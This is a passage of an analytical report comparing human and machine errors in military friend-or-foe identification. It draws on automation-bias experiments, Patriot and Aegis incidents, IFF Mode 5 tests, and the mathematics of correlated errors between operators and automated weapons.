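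In a second experiment, another 24 people used only the position display, and in some trials it showed friends' positions from ten seconds earlier. A person walking briskly covers about 15 metres in that time. Participants shot significantly more friends when the display was delayed, but did not shoot significantly fewer enemies. Warning them about the delay made no difference.

This seems to conflict with Wang's finding that people use an aid better when they know its reliability. One possible reason is that people can use a reliability figure to decide how much weight to give the aid, but can't use a warning about delay to work out where their comrades are now. Participants who knew about the delay could still have become more cautious about shooting at someone missing from the display, but they were strongly inclined to shoot, as were those who didn't know. A warning may therefore need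 to include instructions, such as not to treat an empty spot on the display as evidence of an enemy.

Gettysburg's displays similarly sometimes showed out-of-date IFF replies. An aircraft at 300 knots covers about 1.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so even a short delay can make a reply appear well away from the aircraft that sent it.

### How well people do alone

Some experiments also show how people perform with little or no help. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (2024), Gardony, Whitig and Okano tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed the results of 29. A simulated soldier walked towards the participant along a street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. Participants had to decide from his camouflage pattern whether he was a friend or an enemy, while watching nearby windows for a civilian.

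The researchers made the task harder by blending the two patterns. Across all display conditions, participants were wrong about 27 per cent of targets in a pure friendly or enemy pattern, 30 per cent in a 65–35 blend and 48 per cent in a 51–49 blend, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. Error was 40 per cent for targets that started farther away and 30 per cent for nearer ones. The speed of the responses may partly explain the errors on unblended patterns. Participants took 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 seconds in the team's previous study, which had no points on the screen and no threat of a trial suddenly ending.

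The soldiers were also cautious. They labelled only 34 per cent of the targets in pure patterns as enemies, and these labels were usually more accurate than their "friend" labels. Gardony and his colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire.

Untrained people did worse at identifying aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults instructions for telling their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. In five practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. The standard deviation was 1.21, only slightly above the roughly 1.12 expected from guessing, so most people with a high score had probably been lucky.

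Expectations and a target's appearance also affect people's errors. In an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and met 48 figures, one at a time. Before some blocks of encounters, the researchers told them to expect a general threat. After these warnings, the reservists reported more hostile figures but did not become significantly better at detecting real enemies. They also mistook more friends and neutral people for enemies, though this increase was only marginal. The result fits the Vincennes crew's tendency to interpret new information as signs of an attack, but it is weak evidence by itself.

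In another experiment, Bryant and Smith made some friends look or behave in ways normally associated with enemies. Participants shot more friends, especially if the misleading feature was conspicuous. When they made enemies' features uncertain instead, participants missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends. The fuel tanks on the Black Hawks in 1994 were a conspicuous misleading feature. Teaching the pilots more about Hinds would have helped little, because they needed to know how their own side's helicopters could look.

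### Advice from artificial intelligence

After the practice rounds, Horowitz and Kahn showed each participant ten more aircraft with some or all of the identifying features hidden. Each round had a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, the participant answered and then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The survey described the adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. Participants could then change their answer. In about one round in nine, they received no advice.

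The sample had about 1,000 people from each of nine countries in North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. It represented all adults in seven of them but only urban adults in China and Russia.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This probably understates how persuasive the advice was, because each recommendation was randomly right or wrong and so disagreed with the participant's first answer only about half the time. If people changed their answer only when the adviser disagreed, they did so in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed.

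Horowitz and Kahn expected people with some knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. With other factors held constant, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Familiarity alone had a larger effect, with the rate rising from 19 to 29 per cent and then falling to 22.

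Horowitz and Kahn attribute this rise and fall in how often people changed their answers to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this view, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know more judge its advice better. The rise and fall is fairly clear, but these descriptions of the groups are harder to justify. The people with the most AI background changed their answers even less often than the beginners, whom Horowitz and Kahn call averse to AI. How often people changed their answers can't show which group relied on AI appropriately.

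It matters more whether participants changed their answers at the right times. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of changes were corrections. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps, but few people scored near the top of the index, and only 25 of 9,016 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions. The researchers also could not assign AI knowledge at random, so people who had it may have differed in other ways that helped them.

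The survey did not measure automation bias very well. The AI was right only half the time, so ignoring it would have been reasonable, but participants could not know its accuracy, and the survey had told some of them that the AI was extensively tested. A participant who had just got two out of five right had good reason to listen to it.

Participants with high practice scores changed their answers less often after advice from an AI. Those who got none of the five right switched over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. High scores were probably mostly luck, so this is probably because people who had been told they were doing well became more confident without becoming much better. An operator whose last few identifications happened to be right may similarly dismiss a correct warning.

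A human adviser with extensive training persuaded people most often. When the human adviser was still in training, people were more likely to follow the AI. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to how much testing the AI had received, so publishing test results may not persuade the operators who most doubt a system.

In one condition of Gardony's experiment, soldiers saw only a box around the target. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed the estimated chance that the target was an enemy. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the target approached.

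The added displays had little effect on overall error, but they changed which mistakes soldiers made. The following figures are for targets with a purely friendly or purely enemy pattern.

| Starting distance and display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friend" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
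| Far, bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

Whichever display they used, soldiers stayed cautious about answering "enemy" for near targets. With the added displays, they lost that caution for far targets, and a much larger share of their "enemy" answers were wrong. Gardony and colleagues suggest that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see the target well. That was when they most needed help, but also when the simulated estimate was least accurate.

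The size of this effect is uncertain because the study had few participants and the likely ranges for the box and the dots overlap. The table also apparently contains an error, since the range printed for wrong "enemy" answers with the far bar doesn't include the estimate of 39 per cent. A programming mistake delayed the far targets by about a second. Still, a designer who looked only at overall error would have concluded that the displays were harmless and missed a possible increase in shots at friends.

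### How well machines do alone

None of these experiments included a working identification machine. In Gardony's study, the computer generated an artificial estimate with some randomness. Horowitz and Kahn's "AI algorithm" was a sentence on the screen that was right or wrong by chance, and the Canadian researchers also simulated their aids. The results show how people respond to a machine whose strengths and faults were chosen by the researchers, but not how common those faults are in real machines.

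Reliability figures for identification systems are difficult to find, partly because manufacturers and armed forces keep them secret. Jamieson, who worked on the Canadian experiments, told Motherboard (*Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*) that people would not disclose how reliable their systems were because "that's sensitive information". His team therefore estimates how good an aid would have to be to help a soldier.

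Whether soldiers do better by following a machine depends on the target. Soldiers in Gardony's study correctly identified about 73 per cent of targets in pure camouflage and 52 per cent in the hardest blend. If they had simply obeyed a machine that was right 65 per cent of the time on both, they would have done worse on the first group and better on the second. So a machine can be less accurate than people on average and still be useful, but only if people follow it in the right cases. It would also need information other than the camouflage pattern, because an almost even blend is ambiguous on camera too.

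For image recognition, much depends on whether the machine meets something like its training examples. A standard classifier calculates a score *s* for each type of object it knows, then converts the scores into confidences. Its confidence in type *i* is

*pᵢ* = *e*^*sᵢ* / Σ *e*^*sⱼ*,

where the sum covers all the types it knows. The confidences always add up to 100 per cent, even if the object is none of those types.

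Suppose a classifier can label objects only as tanks or trucks, and its camera picks up a tractor half covered in snow. If the tractor scores 2 as a tank and −1 as a truck, the classifier gives "tank" a confidence of 95 per cent. Scores of 12 and 9 would give the same confidence, because only the difference between them matters. The figure therefore shows which label fits better without showing whether either fits well. An operator who reads it as a 95 per cent chance that the object is a tank may be badly mistaken.

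Snow, dust or fog can make even a familiar vehicle hard to identify by hiding its outline or changing its contrast with the background. Developers can add images of these conditions to the training set, but they can't photograph every vehicle in every combination of weather, damage, angle and camouflage. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who argued that the battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and test a system. Gardony and colleagues write that target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing surroundings that their training data do not fully represent.

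Two possible remedies require the machine to estimate its own uncertainty. It can leave a target unlabeled when its uncertainty is too high, which passes the hardest cases to a person who may do no better. Alternatively, it can show its uncertainty to the operator, but the results then depend on how the operator reads the display. In Gardony's study, soldiers became less cautious with far targets even though the display was designed to show uncertainty.

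Opponents can also try to cause errors. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, note that small changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel something it would otherwise recognise. In one example they cite, a person fooled an image classifier by wearing a printed picture.

Military developers may try to save money by retraining part of a large public model, such as one that recognises vehicles for self-driving cars, on military aircraft. Feldman and colleagues warn that an enemy can download the same public model and search it for weaknesses. Retraining changes only a small part of the model, so many of those weaknesses would probably remain. A model built in secret would be harder to study but cost more.

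Their argument shows that this type of attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against a moving aircraft seen from different angles and in changing light. Image recognition has also improved greatly since 2019, so old failures are a poor guide to how often current systems make mistakes. But the conversion from scores to confidences still has the same limitation wherever developers use it without a separate check for unfamiliar objects.

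### From simulated targets to combat

The proportion of enemies in an experiment may be very different from the proportion in combat. In Iraq in 2003, there were nine missile attacks and 41,000 friendly sorties. A machine that classified every object as friendly would have been right 99.98 per cent of the time but would have stopped no missiles. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of whether a system is safe or effective. A fair comparison between a person and a machine would give both the same targets under the same conditions, and report separately how many enemies each missed and how many friends each classified as hostile.

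Even separate error rates for friends and enemies can mislead when enemies are rarer than they were in the experiment. Take someone who recognises 90 per cent of enemies and mistakes 5 per cent of friends for enemies. In an experiment with 50 of each, about 5 per cent of that person's "enemy" calls are wrong. With 1 enemy among 100 targets, about 85 per cent are wrong. When enemies are rare, a person might demand more evidence before calling a target an enemy, which would save friends, but might also stop looking closely. The soldiers at Tower 22 missed a drone at the end of a long night shift, whereas a volunteer in a 90-minute experiment knows that another target will appear soon.

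Volunteers also know that nobody will die. To create pressure, Gardony's team awarded points and gave each trial a 0.5 per cent chance of ending early, with an enemy shooting first. Responses were about five times faster than in the previous study. Real danger could change behaviour even more, and in ways an experiment may not predict. Some people might fire sooner, and others might follow the machine because they have no time to think.

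Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for military operators, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to respond differently. The second reason is doubtful, because training can make operators more cautious or more trusting. The soldiers in Gardony's study were cautious about shooting, apparently because of their training, and Patriot crews had learned to trust their system without question. The survey is therefore better evidence of how new recruits might treat an AI adviser than of how an experienced crew would.

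People in very different settings have trouble judging how reliable an aid is, and poor visibility makes them rely on it more. Both tendencies probably carry over to combat, and they fit what happened with Patriot and on Gettysburg. The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over, since they depend on the images, the time limit and the share of enemies in each experiment.

The experiments also usually limited participants to deciding whether a target was an enemy, while a real operator can sometimes get better evidence first. Larry Lewis, whose 2019 report for the research organisation CNA is discussed by Brookings, suggests letting an uncrewed vehicle wait or move closer to a possible threat, since no one dies if the machine is lost. Error rates in Gardony's experiment were ten percentage points lower for targets that started 25 metres nearer, which suggests that moving closer could reduce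 both kinds of mistake. Moving closer would be of little help to a ship's crew facing a missile that is six seconds away.

The Canadian agency had intended to check its laboratory findings in a field exercise. Bryant considered Bold Quest Plus, held at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008, but it offered no direct way to measure the human performance he wanted to study. Organisers generally resist changing an exercise to suit an experiment because the changes would disrupt training. Forward air controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets and are central to identifying them, were helping to run the exercise instead of taking part, so they produced no data. The agency cancelled the field test.

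## Error rates across the cases

Researchers who run an experiment know how many friendly targets each participant saw, so they can calculate an error rate. In war, investigators record the shootdowns, but hardly anyone records the far larger number of friendly aircraft that crews tracked and left alone. Error rates from combat are therefore rough, and the same two mistakes can look alarming or negligible depending on what they are compared with.

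### Friendly fire in earlier wars

In every case with good data, the Office of Technology Assessment found that friendly fire caused more than 2 per cent of casualties, the share military writers had long used as a rule of thumb. The best evidence comes from a few medical surveys, because standard casualty forms did not list friendly fire as a cause. The table uses the US Army's narrow definition, which covers only firing on friends mistaken for the enemy. The exception is the Gulf War figure, which also includes some accidents, such as a missile malfunction.

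| Survey | Deaths studied | Share from friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 15% |
| Bougainville, autopsies only | 91 | 24% |
| Vietnam, autopsies, 1967–68 | 500 | 10% |
| Gulf War, 1991 | 146 | 24% |

The two Bougainville rows come from the same campaign, and the closer examination gave the higher figure. This suggests that ordinary records miss many cases, although the bodies doctors examined may not have been typical. The Vietnam figure is probably too low, because researchers could count only wounds from weapons that were almost certainly in American or allied hands.

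Sometimes ammunition left evidence of who had fired it. After a night battle off Guadalcanal in the Second World War, the crew of the cruiser USS Atlanta found 19 hits from shells containing green dye, the colour assigned to another American cruiser. In the 1991 Gulf War, American tank shells left traces of depleted uranium on whatever they hit. The war's 35 friendly-fire deaths, about 24 per cent of American combat deaths, may therefore look high partly because investigators could recognise more of them.

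These survey figures also cover much more than mistaken identity, so they are a baseline for friendly fire in general but not for how often people misidentify what they see. In an Army sample of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, misidentification was the main cause in 26 per cent and poor coordination in 45 per cent. Nine of the 35 Gulf War deaths came from a missile that malfunctioned, a radar-seeking missile that hit an American radar unit, or a shell that burst early.

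The invasion of Sicily provides something closer to an error rate, because the number of friendly aircraft is known. On 11 July 1943, 144 American transports carried about 2,000 paratroops over their own side's ships and troops. Commanders had told the gunners to expect them, but German bombers had attacked a few hours earlier. One machine-gunner opened fire and the others joined in. They shot down 23 transports, or 16 per cent, damaged another 37, and killed 141 paratroops and airmen. Two days later, anti-aircraft fire hit more than half the transports in a British drop.

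The Office of Technology Assessment calls the American disaster the worst anti-aircraft fratricide of the war, so its 16 per cent rate is not typical. Gunners can do this badly just after an attack, even when they have been told that friendly aircraft are coming.

### Why a share of deaths is not an error rate

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make them. The Gulf War figure of 24 per cent is instead the share of American combat deaths caused by friendly fire, so it also depends on how many Americans the enemy killed. Iraq's forces killed about 113. If they had killed ten times as many, the friendly-fire share would have been 3 per cent, even with the same number of American mistakes.

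The Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned preferred to compare the 35 friendly-fire deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, a ratio below 0.2 per cent. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this comparison suited a war between equals, in which relative losses help decide who wins. It argued that when victory is not in doubt, planners should compare friendly fire with other causes of their own side's deaths and deal with the largest first. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but neither comparison measures how likely a crew is to misidentify an aircraft.

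Even an error rate based on shots fired depends on which shots it includes. At the Army's National Training Center in California, 3.6 per cent of simulated artillery missions hit friendly forces. Only about a third of the missions hit anything, so among those the rate was roughly a tenth.

Counts of fratricide also leave out missed hostiles. In 1991, strict rules of engagement helped the US-led coalition avoid shooting down any of its own aircraft. Critics alleged that the same rules had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down a US Navy jet. The Pentagon was uncertain but believed a ground-launched missile had hit the jet.

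### Patriot's two mistakes in 2003

The Army's figure of 18 per cent for Iraq is the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friends, two out of 11. So few engagements give a very imprecise estimate of any underlying rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 per cent.

Friendly pilots flew 41,000 sorties, so the two mistakes amount to one per 20,500 sorties. The confidence interval is wide, from about 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 170,000, and is valid only if the mistakes were independent. That is doubtful because the crews had the same kind of software and training.

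These two figures describe the same events. Let *N_F* be the number of friendly sorties and *N_E* the number of enemy missiles. Let *a* be the chance that Patriot engages a friendly aircraft on a given sortie, and *h* the share of enemy missiles that it engages. The expected share of engagements that are mistakes is then approximately

*S* = *aN_F* / (*aN_F* + *hN_E*).

In Iraq, *a* was 2/41,000. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so *h* was 1. The formula gives 2/(2 + 9), or 18 per cent. It can also be written in terms of odds:

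*S*/(1 − *S*) = (*a*/*h*) × (*N_F*/*N_E*).

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to 1. The exact figure is 4,556 to 1. Multiplying 4,556 by 1/20,500 gives odds of 2 to 9, again a probability of 18 per cent.

Because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles, a small chance of error per sortie produced a large share of mistaken engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and still hit two friendly aircraft, 0.2 per cent of its engagements would have been mistaken. If Iraq had fired none and Patriot had still hit the two aircraft, the share would have been 100 per cent. Its ability to recognise friendly aircraft would have been the same in both cases as in the actual war.

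Even one mistake in 20,500 sorties would mean about 20 shootdowns in a war with 400,000 sorties. The Army had good reason to be alarmed, even though 18 per cent is a poor measure of how well its crews and software distinguished aircraft from missiles.

Sorties are also only a rough count of the chances for error. Some pilots never flew near a Patriot battery, while others passed several on the way out and again on the way back. The Defense Science Board's estimate of "millions" of possible observations implies fewer than two mistaken engagements per million. But the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire on their own after the second shootdown, so later flights faced much less risk. If pilots flew the sorties evenly over the war's 30 days, they had completed about 18,000 by then, and two mistakes in that many sorties is a rate of one in 9,000.

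None of these figures separates the machine's errors from the crew's. In the simplest case, *a* = *mc*, where *m* is the chance that the computer shows a friendly aircraft as a missile at some point in a sortie, and *c* is the chance that the crew then fires. One shootdown per 20,500 sorties could mean that the computer made a mistake once in 20,500 sorties and the crew never caught it, or that the computer made a mistake once in 205 sorties and the crew caught 99 out of 100.

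The soldiers' accounts of false missiles on their screens suggest that the computer's mistakes were much more common than the shootdowns. However, some of those missiles matched no real aircraft, and no public source gives a count.

Patriot missed none of the nine hostile missiles, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 34 per cent. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. The Defense Science Board still considered them fairly demanding targets, because they had short ranges and commanders wanted to hit possible chemical warheads at high altitude.

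### The cases side by side

| Case | Time available | Friends and enemies | State of IFF | Who or what selected the target | Who decided to fire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Ten scheduled airline flights that day; usually one F-14 patrol | Correct civilian-style reply, plus a military reply from elsewhere | Crew | Captain | 290 dead |
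| Jarrett, 1991 | Seconds | Friendly ships; probably no missile in range | Irrelevant to chaff | Gun | Gun, in automatic mode | Battleship hit, no deaths |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | No urgent limit | Two friendly helicopters, no enemy | One brief reply, otherwise none | Pilots | Lead pilot | 26 dead |
| Yūgiri, 1996 | Probably about 25 seconds between jet and target | One friendly jet, no enemy | No known role | Probably the gun | Gunnery officer | Jet lost, no deaths |
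| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Under 10 seconds or about a minute | About 4,600 friendly sorties per enemy missile | Transponder failed | Software | Battery crew | 2 dead |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Seconds | As above | Role unclear | Software | Disputed: a command post's order, possibly misunderstood | 1 dead |
| Tower 22, 2024 | About 4 minutes | One friendly drone, one enemy drone | No known role | Nobody | Nobody raised the alarm | 3 dead |
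| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not public | At least three friendly jets; real attacks earlier | Faulty | Crew | Captain | Jet lost, no deaths |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Three friendly jets; enemy drones nearby | Unknown | Apparently the pilot, perhaps with help | Apparently the pilot | Three jets lost, no deaths |

The F-15 pilots over Iraq had more time than anyone else in these cases and still killed 26 people, so more time does not reliably prevent mistakes. The death tolls are a poor measure of how bad each mistake was, since the Vincennes hit an airliner full of passengers, while the crews of all three F-15Es over Kuwait ejected.

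In most of these mistaken shots, no enemy of the expected kind was present. No Iranian F-14 was approaching Vincennes, and no Iraqi helicopters were flying where the F-15 pilots thought they saw them. When no enemy is present, a crew that expects one has no correct target to shoot, however good it is at telling friend from foe.

The table includes only incidents in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often people or machines fail. Correct decisions, such as a crew holding fire on an airliner, go unreported. As a hypothetical example, if people identified a million aircraft and made 100 mistakes, while a machine identified 10,000 and made ten, a list of known failures would contain ten times as many human mistakes even though the machine's error rate was ten times as high.

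Even counting correct shots does not solve the problem. Before the Black Hawks, allied fighters in the northern Iraq operation had shot down one aircraft. If that one was correctly identified, half of the operation's fighter engagements were mistakes, an even higher share than Patriot's. But the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. On the night of Gettysburg's mistake, its strike group shot down four enemy missiles and drones, and the cruiser fired at two friendly jets. At least two of the six targets were mistakes, but the share is that high only because the count covers a night on which something went badly wrong.

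### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compared two similar systems operated by different services, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, to separate the effect of automation from that of training and doctrine.

Both systems offer manual or automatic identification and semi-automatic or automatic firing, but Aegis has somewhat finer controls for identification. Its crew can separately tell the computer to send IFF challenges in a certain area, assign identities, or remove false tracks such as those caused by weather.

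The Army and Navy used these choices differently. The Army's guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and Army training emphasised speed and routine. The Navy had several qualified sailors assess a track, which they could do by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be "functioning improperly" and advised crews to send aircraft to investigate a contact that did not reply.

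Kahn and her colleagues conclude that the Army chose to rely more on the machine and the Navy more on its operators. They use Vincennes to show that the Navy's approach can also fail. Their claim that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian goes too far, because the system could not determine an aircraft's type. But Aegis had the correct altitude and transponder code, so the case still supports their point that people can misread good data.

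A Patriot crew chose to fire at the Tornado after software had misclassified it, and the captain of Vincennes chose to fire at an airliner that his crew had misidentified. Turning off automatic firing would not have changed either decision. Training seems more important in the Tornado case, because Patriot crews had learned not to question the computer's classifications.

However, under the same 1991 Navy manual, crews "must assume that the contact is an enemy" if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. Even a crew that knew its equipment might be faulty could have to treat a contact without a correct reply as hostile. Gettysburg's crew made its mistake a month after Kahn and her colleagues published their comparison. The crew also used Aegis, and the sailors on duty did not know that their IFF was failing.

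The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from training. Two people conducted engagements from a Patriot battery's control van, compared with a whole room of people on an Aegis cruiser. In 2003, Patriot crews were watching mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave less time to respond than approaching aircraft do. The record also contains only a few failures on each side, and there is no public count of the friendly tracks that either service's crews handled correctly.

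The Army's later changes to Patriot do not separate these effects either, because the Army tested new software and a new command post together, with a crew that had not reached the required standard. A better experiment would use similar crews and the same simulated attack, and vary only the crews' training or the weapon's mode.

### Published tests of Mode 5

Mode 5, the newer encrypted form of IFF, should reduce mistakes by people and machines, since both use its replies. The Pentagon's public test reports describe real progress but do not give figures for how often Mode 5 fails to identify a friendly aircraft.

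The Navy downgraded a full operational test planned for July 2009 to an assessment because the Air Force's F-15s were not ready. According to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, the assessment found false targets, tracks that swapped identities, and reliability below the required level. Mode 5 was also incompatible in several ways with Aegis on destroyers. Swapped identities are especially dangerous because they can mark an enemy as a friend and a friend as unknown at the same time.

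The full test followed in October and November 2011, but bad weather cut it short. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* reported a "significant improvement" over Mode 4 and no hardware or software failures. But the testers found short battery life, anti-tamper devices that went off too easily and difficulty loading the secret keys.

The connection to ships was more worrying, because problems in joining Mode 5 to Aegis could cause "incorrect engagement decisions with potentially severe consequences". Cooperative Engagement Capability, the Navy's radar-sharing network, also did not pass on Mode 5 identities accurately and promptly. In 2024, sailors on Gettysburg described IFF replies that failed to match that network's tracks. The Pentagon had known for more than a decade that this connection could fail, but no public evidence shows that the sailors saw the same fault, and the Navy had changed its software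 since 2011.

In the June 2013 joint test, allied and American aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, found that Mode 5 equipment on a range of aircraft, including F-15s, F-16s and several types of helicopter, worked together. It also found deficiencies in how Patriot and Aegis sent challenges, and recommended that both return for another joint test. The details are in a classified assessment, so the public results are least complete for Patriot and Aegis, the two weapons most relevant here. Mode 5 was still on DOT&E's oversight list in the 2019 financial year.

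Even a perfect result in a test of this size could not rule out rare failures. If no failures occur in *n* independent trials, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For 272 sorties, that limit is about 1 in 90. Showing a rate below Patriot's 1 in 20,500 would take about 61,500 sorties without a failure. Each sortie can include many IFF challenges, which provides more trials, but challenges to the same aircraft are not independent if its transponder is broken or has the wrong key.

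### Frightened people and unprepared machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued that machines could eventually make fewer unlawful or mistaken attacks than human soldiers. A robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can wait when identification is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cites the Vincennes as an example of people fitting new information to what they already believe, a mistake he thinks a machine could avoid.

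Sicily is good evidence for Arkin's point about fear, because the gunners had just been through an air raid and fired even though they knew friendly aircraft were coming. A machine that followed its firing rules would not have joined in just because a nearby gun had started shooting. Vincennes supports Arkin less clearly. A computer would not have reported a climb as a descent, but it would probably still have fired if it had relied on the crew's labels and orders.

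Arkin's point about self-preservation applies best to a robot that carries nobody. Although a warship's automatic gun cannot fear death, the people on board can die if it waits too long to fire. Designers and commanders have to decide how much risk to accept on their behalf. If they set the gun to fire at anything doubtful, it will shoot as quickly as a frightened crew would, and more consistently.

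Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, accepts that machines can outperform people at some tasks, but argues that they do badly in situations their designers did not foresee, while people can sometimes recognise that the usual rules no longer fit. Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot, calls this problem brittleness. He says Patriot's designers wrongly expected automation to remove many human mistakes and reduce the need for training.

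The clearest example is the Tornado, which the software misidentified because its criteria for a missile were too broad, not because of fear. Officers reportedly checked a second F/A-18's flight data and held fire, which suggests that people can catch a brittle system's errors.

Hawley also cites civil aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration spent more than $3.5 billion on a new air traffic control system before abandoning it. Controllers were reluctant to accept the system, and tests suggested that it might not be reliable enough. The example shows that civilian systems can be brittle too, and that testing can catch an unreliable system before it goes into service.

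Arkin describes what a well-designed machine could do, while his critics Scharre and Hawley stress how existing ones have failed, so they are partly discussing different machines. A bad Patriot classifier from 2003 does not prove that a better one is impossible. But an army has to decide how much to trust the machine it has, and even better software would have to handle unusual aircraft, damaged equipment and missing data. Human judgement also varies, and the F-15 pilots over Iraq drew a far too confident conclusion from an ambiguous situation.

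### Which conditions favour each

The case for automation is strongest when a weapon must act within seconds, its target behaves very differently from anything friendly, and commanders can keep friendly forces out of the area. A warship facing a sea-skimming missile in open water nearly meets these conditions. A heavy ballistic missile attack is similar, because there may be too many targets for people to approve one by one. Machines are also better than people at routine jobs such as tracking whether an aircraft is climbing, and they do not tire during a twelve-hour shift.

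Human operators are more useful when friends greatly outnumber enemies and there is time to get information the machine lacks. They can call the carrier to ask whether its jets have landed, check an airline schedule or send an aircraft to look. They can also notice that a screen showing 15 missiles at once is probably wrong. But tired, frightened or badly informed operators often fail to do these things.

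In the Army's simulated tank battles, friendly fire became less common at shorter ranges, where targets were easier to recognise, but became common again at very short range because the fighting was chaotic. A longer-range weapon can make targets harder to identify, but it can also give the crew more time to identify them.

Most wars combine conditions that favour machines with others that favour people. In 2003, Patriot batteries had to deal with fast missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft, and no single firing mode suited both.

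The available evidence does not support an overall ranking of people and machines by error rate, partly because the full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified and the Navy blacked out many of the Gettysburg investigators' conclusions. Some of the necessary data may never have existed. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Army testers treated operators' effect on a system's performance as a secondary matter that they could mostly cover with questionnaires. Operators new to a system often can't report what they have missed, so a questionnaire is a poor way to measure their errors.

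A fair comparison would need the number of friendly and enemy tracks, how many of each the software misclassified, how many of those errors the crew corrected, and how many correct classifications the crew changed to wrong ones. Armed forces could collect these counts in exercises and publish the rates without revealing identification codes or radar signatures.

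## Why people and machines that share identification data fail together

A human check on an automatic weapon works only if the person can be right when the machine is wrong. In the formula given earlier for Patriot's mistakes, *a* = *mc*, *m* is the chance that the computer shows a friendly aircraft as a missile, and *c* is the chance that the crew then fires. A crew that rarely makes mistakes overall can still have a *c* close to 1, because *c* covers only aircraft that the machine has already misclassified, and whatever caused that error may also mislead the crew.

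Errors are correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. Air defences can end up with correlated errors in at least three ways:

- Shared data: the operator and the machine read the same faulty IFF result.
- Deference: the operator accepts the machine's answer without testing it against anything else.
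- Shared software: many weapons run the same program, so they misjudge the same kinds of object.

Operators' deference to machines and their reliance on the same faulty data need different remedies. Telling operators to be more sceptical may reduce deference, but rechecking the same faulty display gives a sceptical operator no new information.

### Two checks with one cause

Suppose a machine and an operator each mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy 1 per cent of the time, and the weapon fires only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with one aircraft in 10,000. Now suppose that 20 per cent of each one's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a dead transponder. The chance that both are wrong becomes

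0.2 × 0.01 + (0.8 × 0.01)² = 0.002064,

or about 1 in 485. The operator and the machine are each as accurate as before, but the pair fails about 20 times as often.

The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever errors are rare and more than a tiny fraction of them are shared. The shared cause accounts for 0.002 of the total rate of 0.002064. Better training and software could remove every separate error and still improve the rate only from 1 in 485 to 1 in 500. Removing half of the shared errors would improve it to about 1 in 940.

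Deference can do even more damage. Let *d* be the share of cases in which the operator accepts the machine's answer without checking, and *e* the operator's error rate when checking. Then

*c* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*e*.

If the operator skips the check half the time and otherwise errs 1 per cent of the time, *c* is about 0.5 and the pair fails on about one aircraft in 200. Shared data raises *e* instead, so in the example with the dead transponder, an operator who never skips the check still accepts about 21 per cent of the machine's mistakes.

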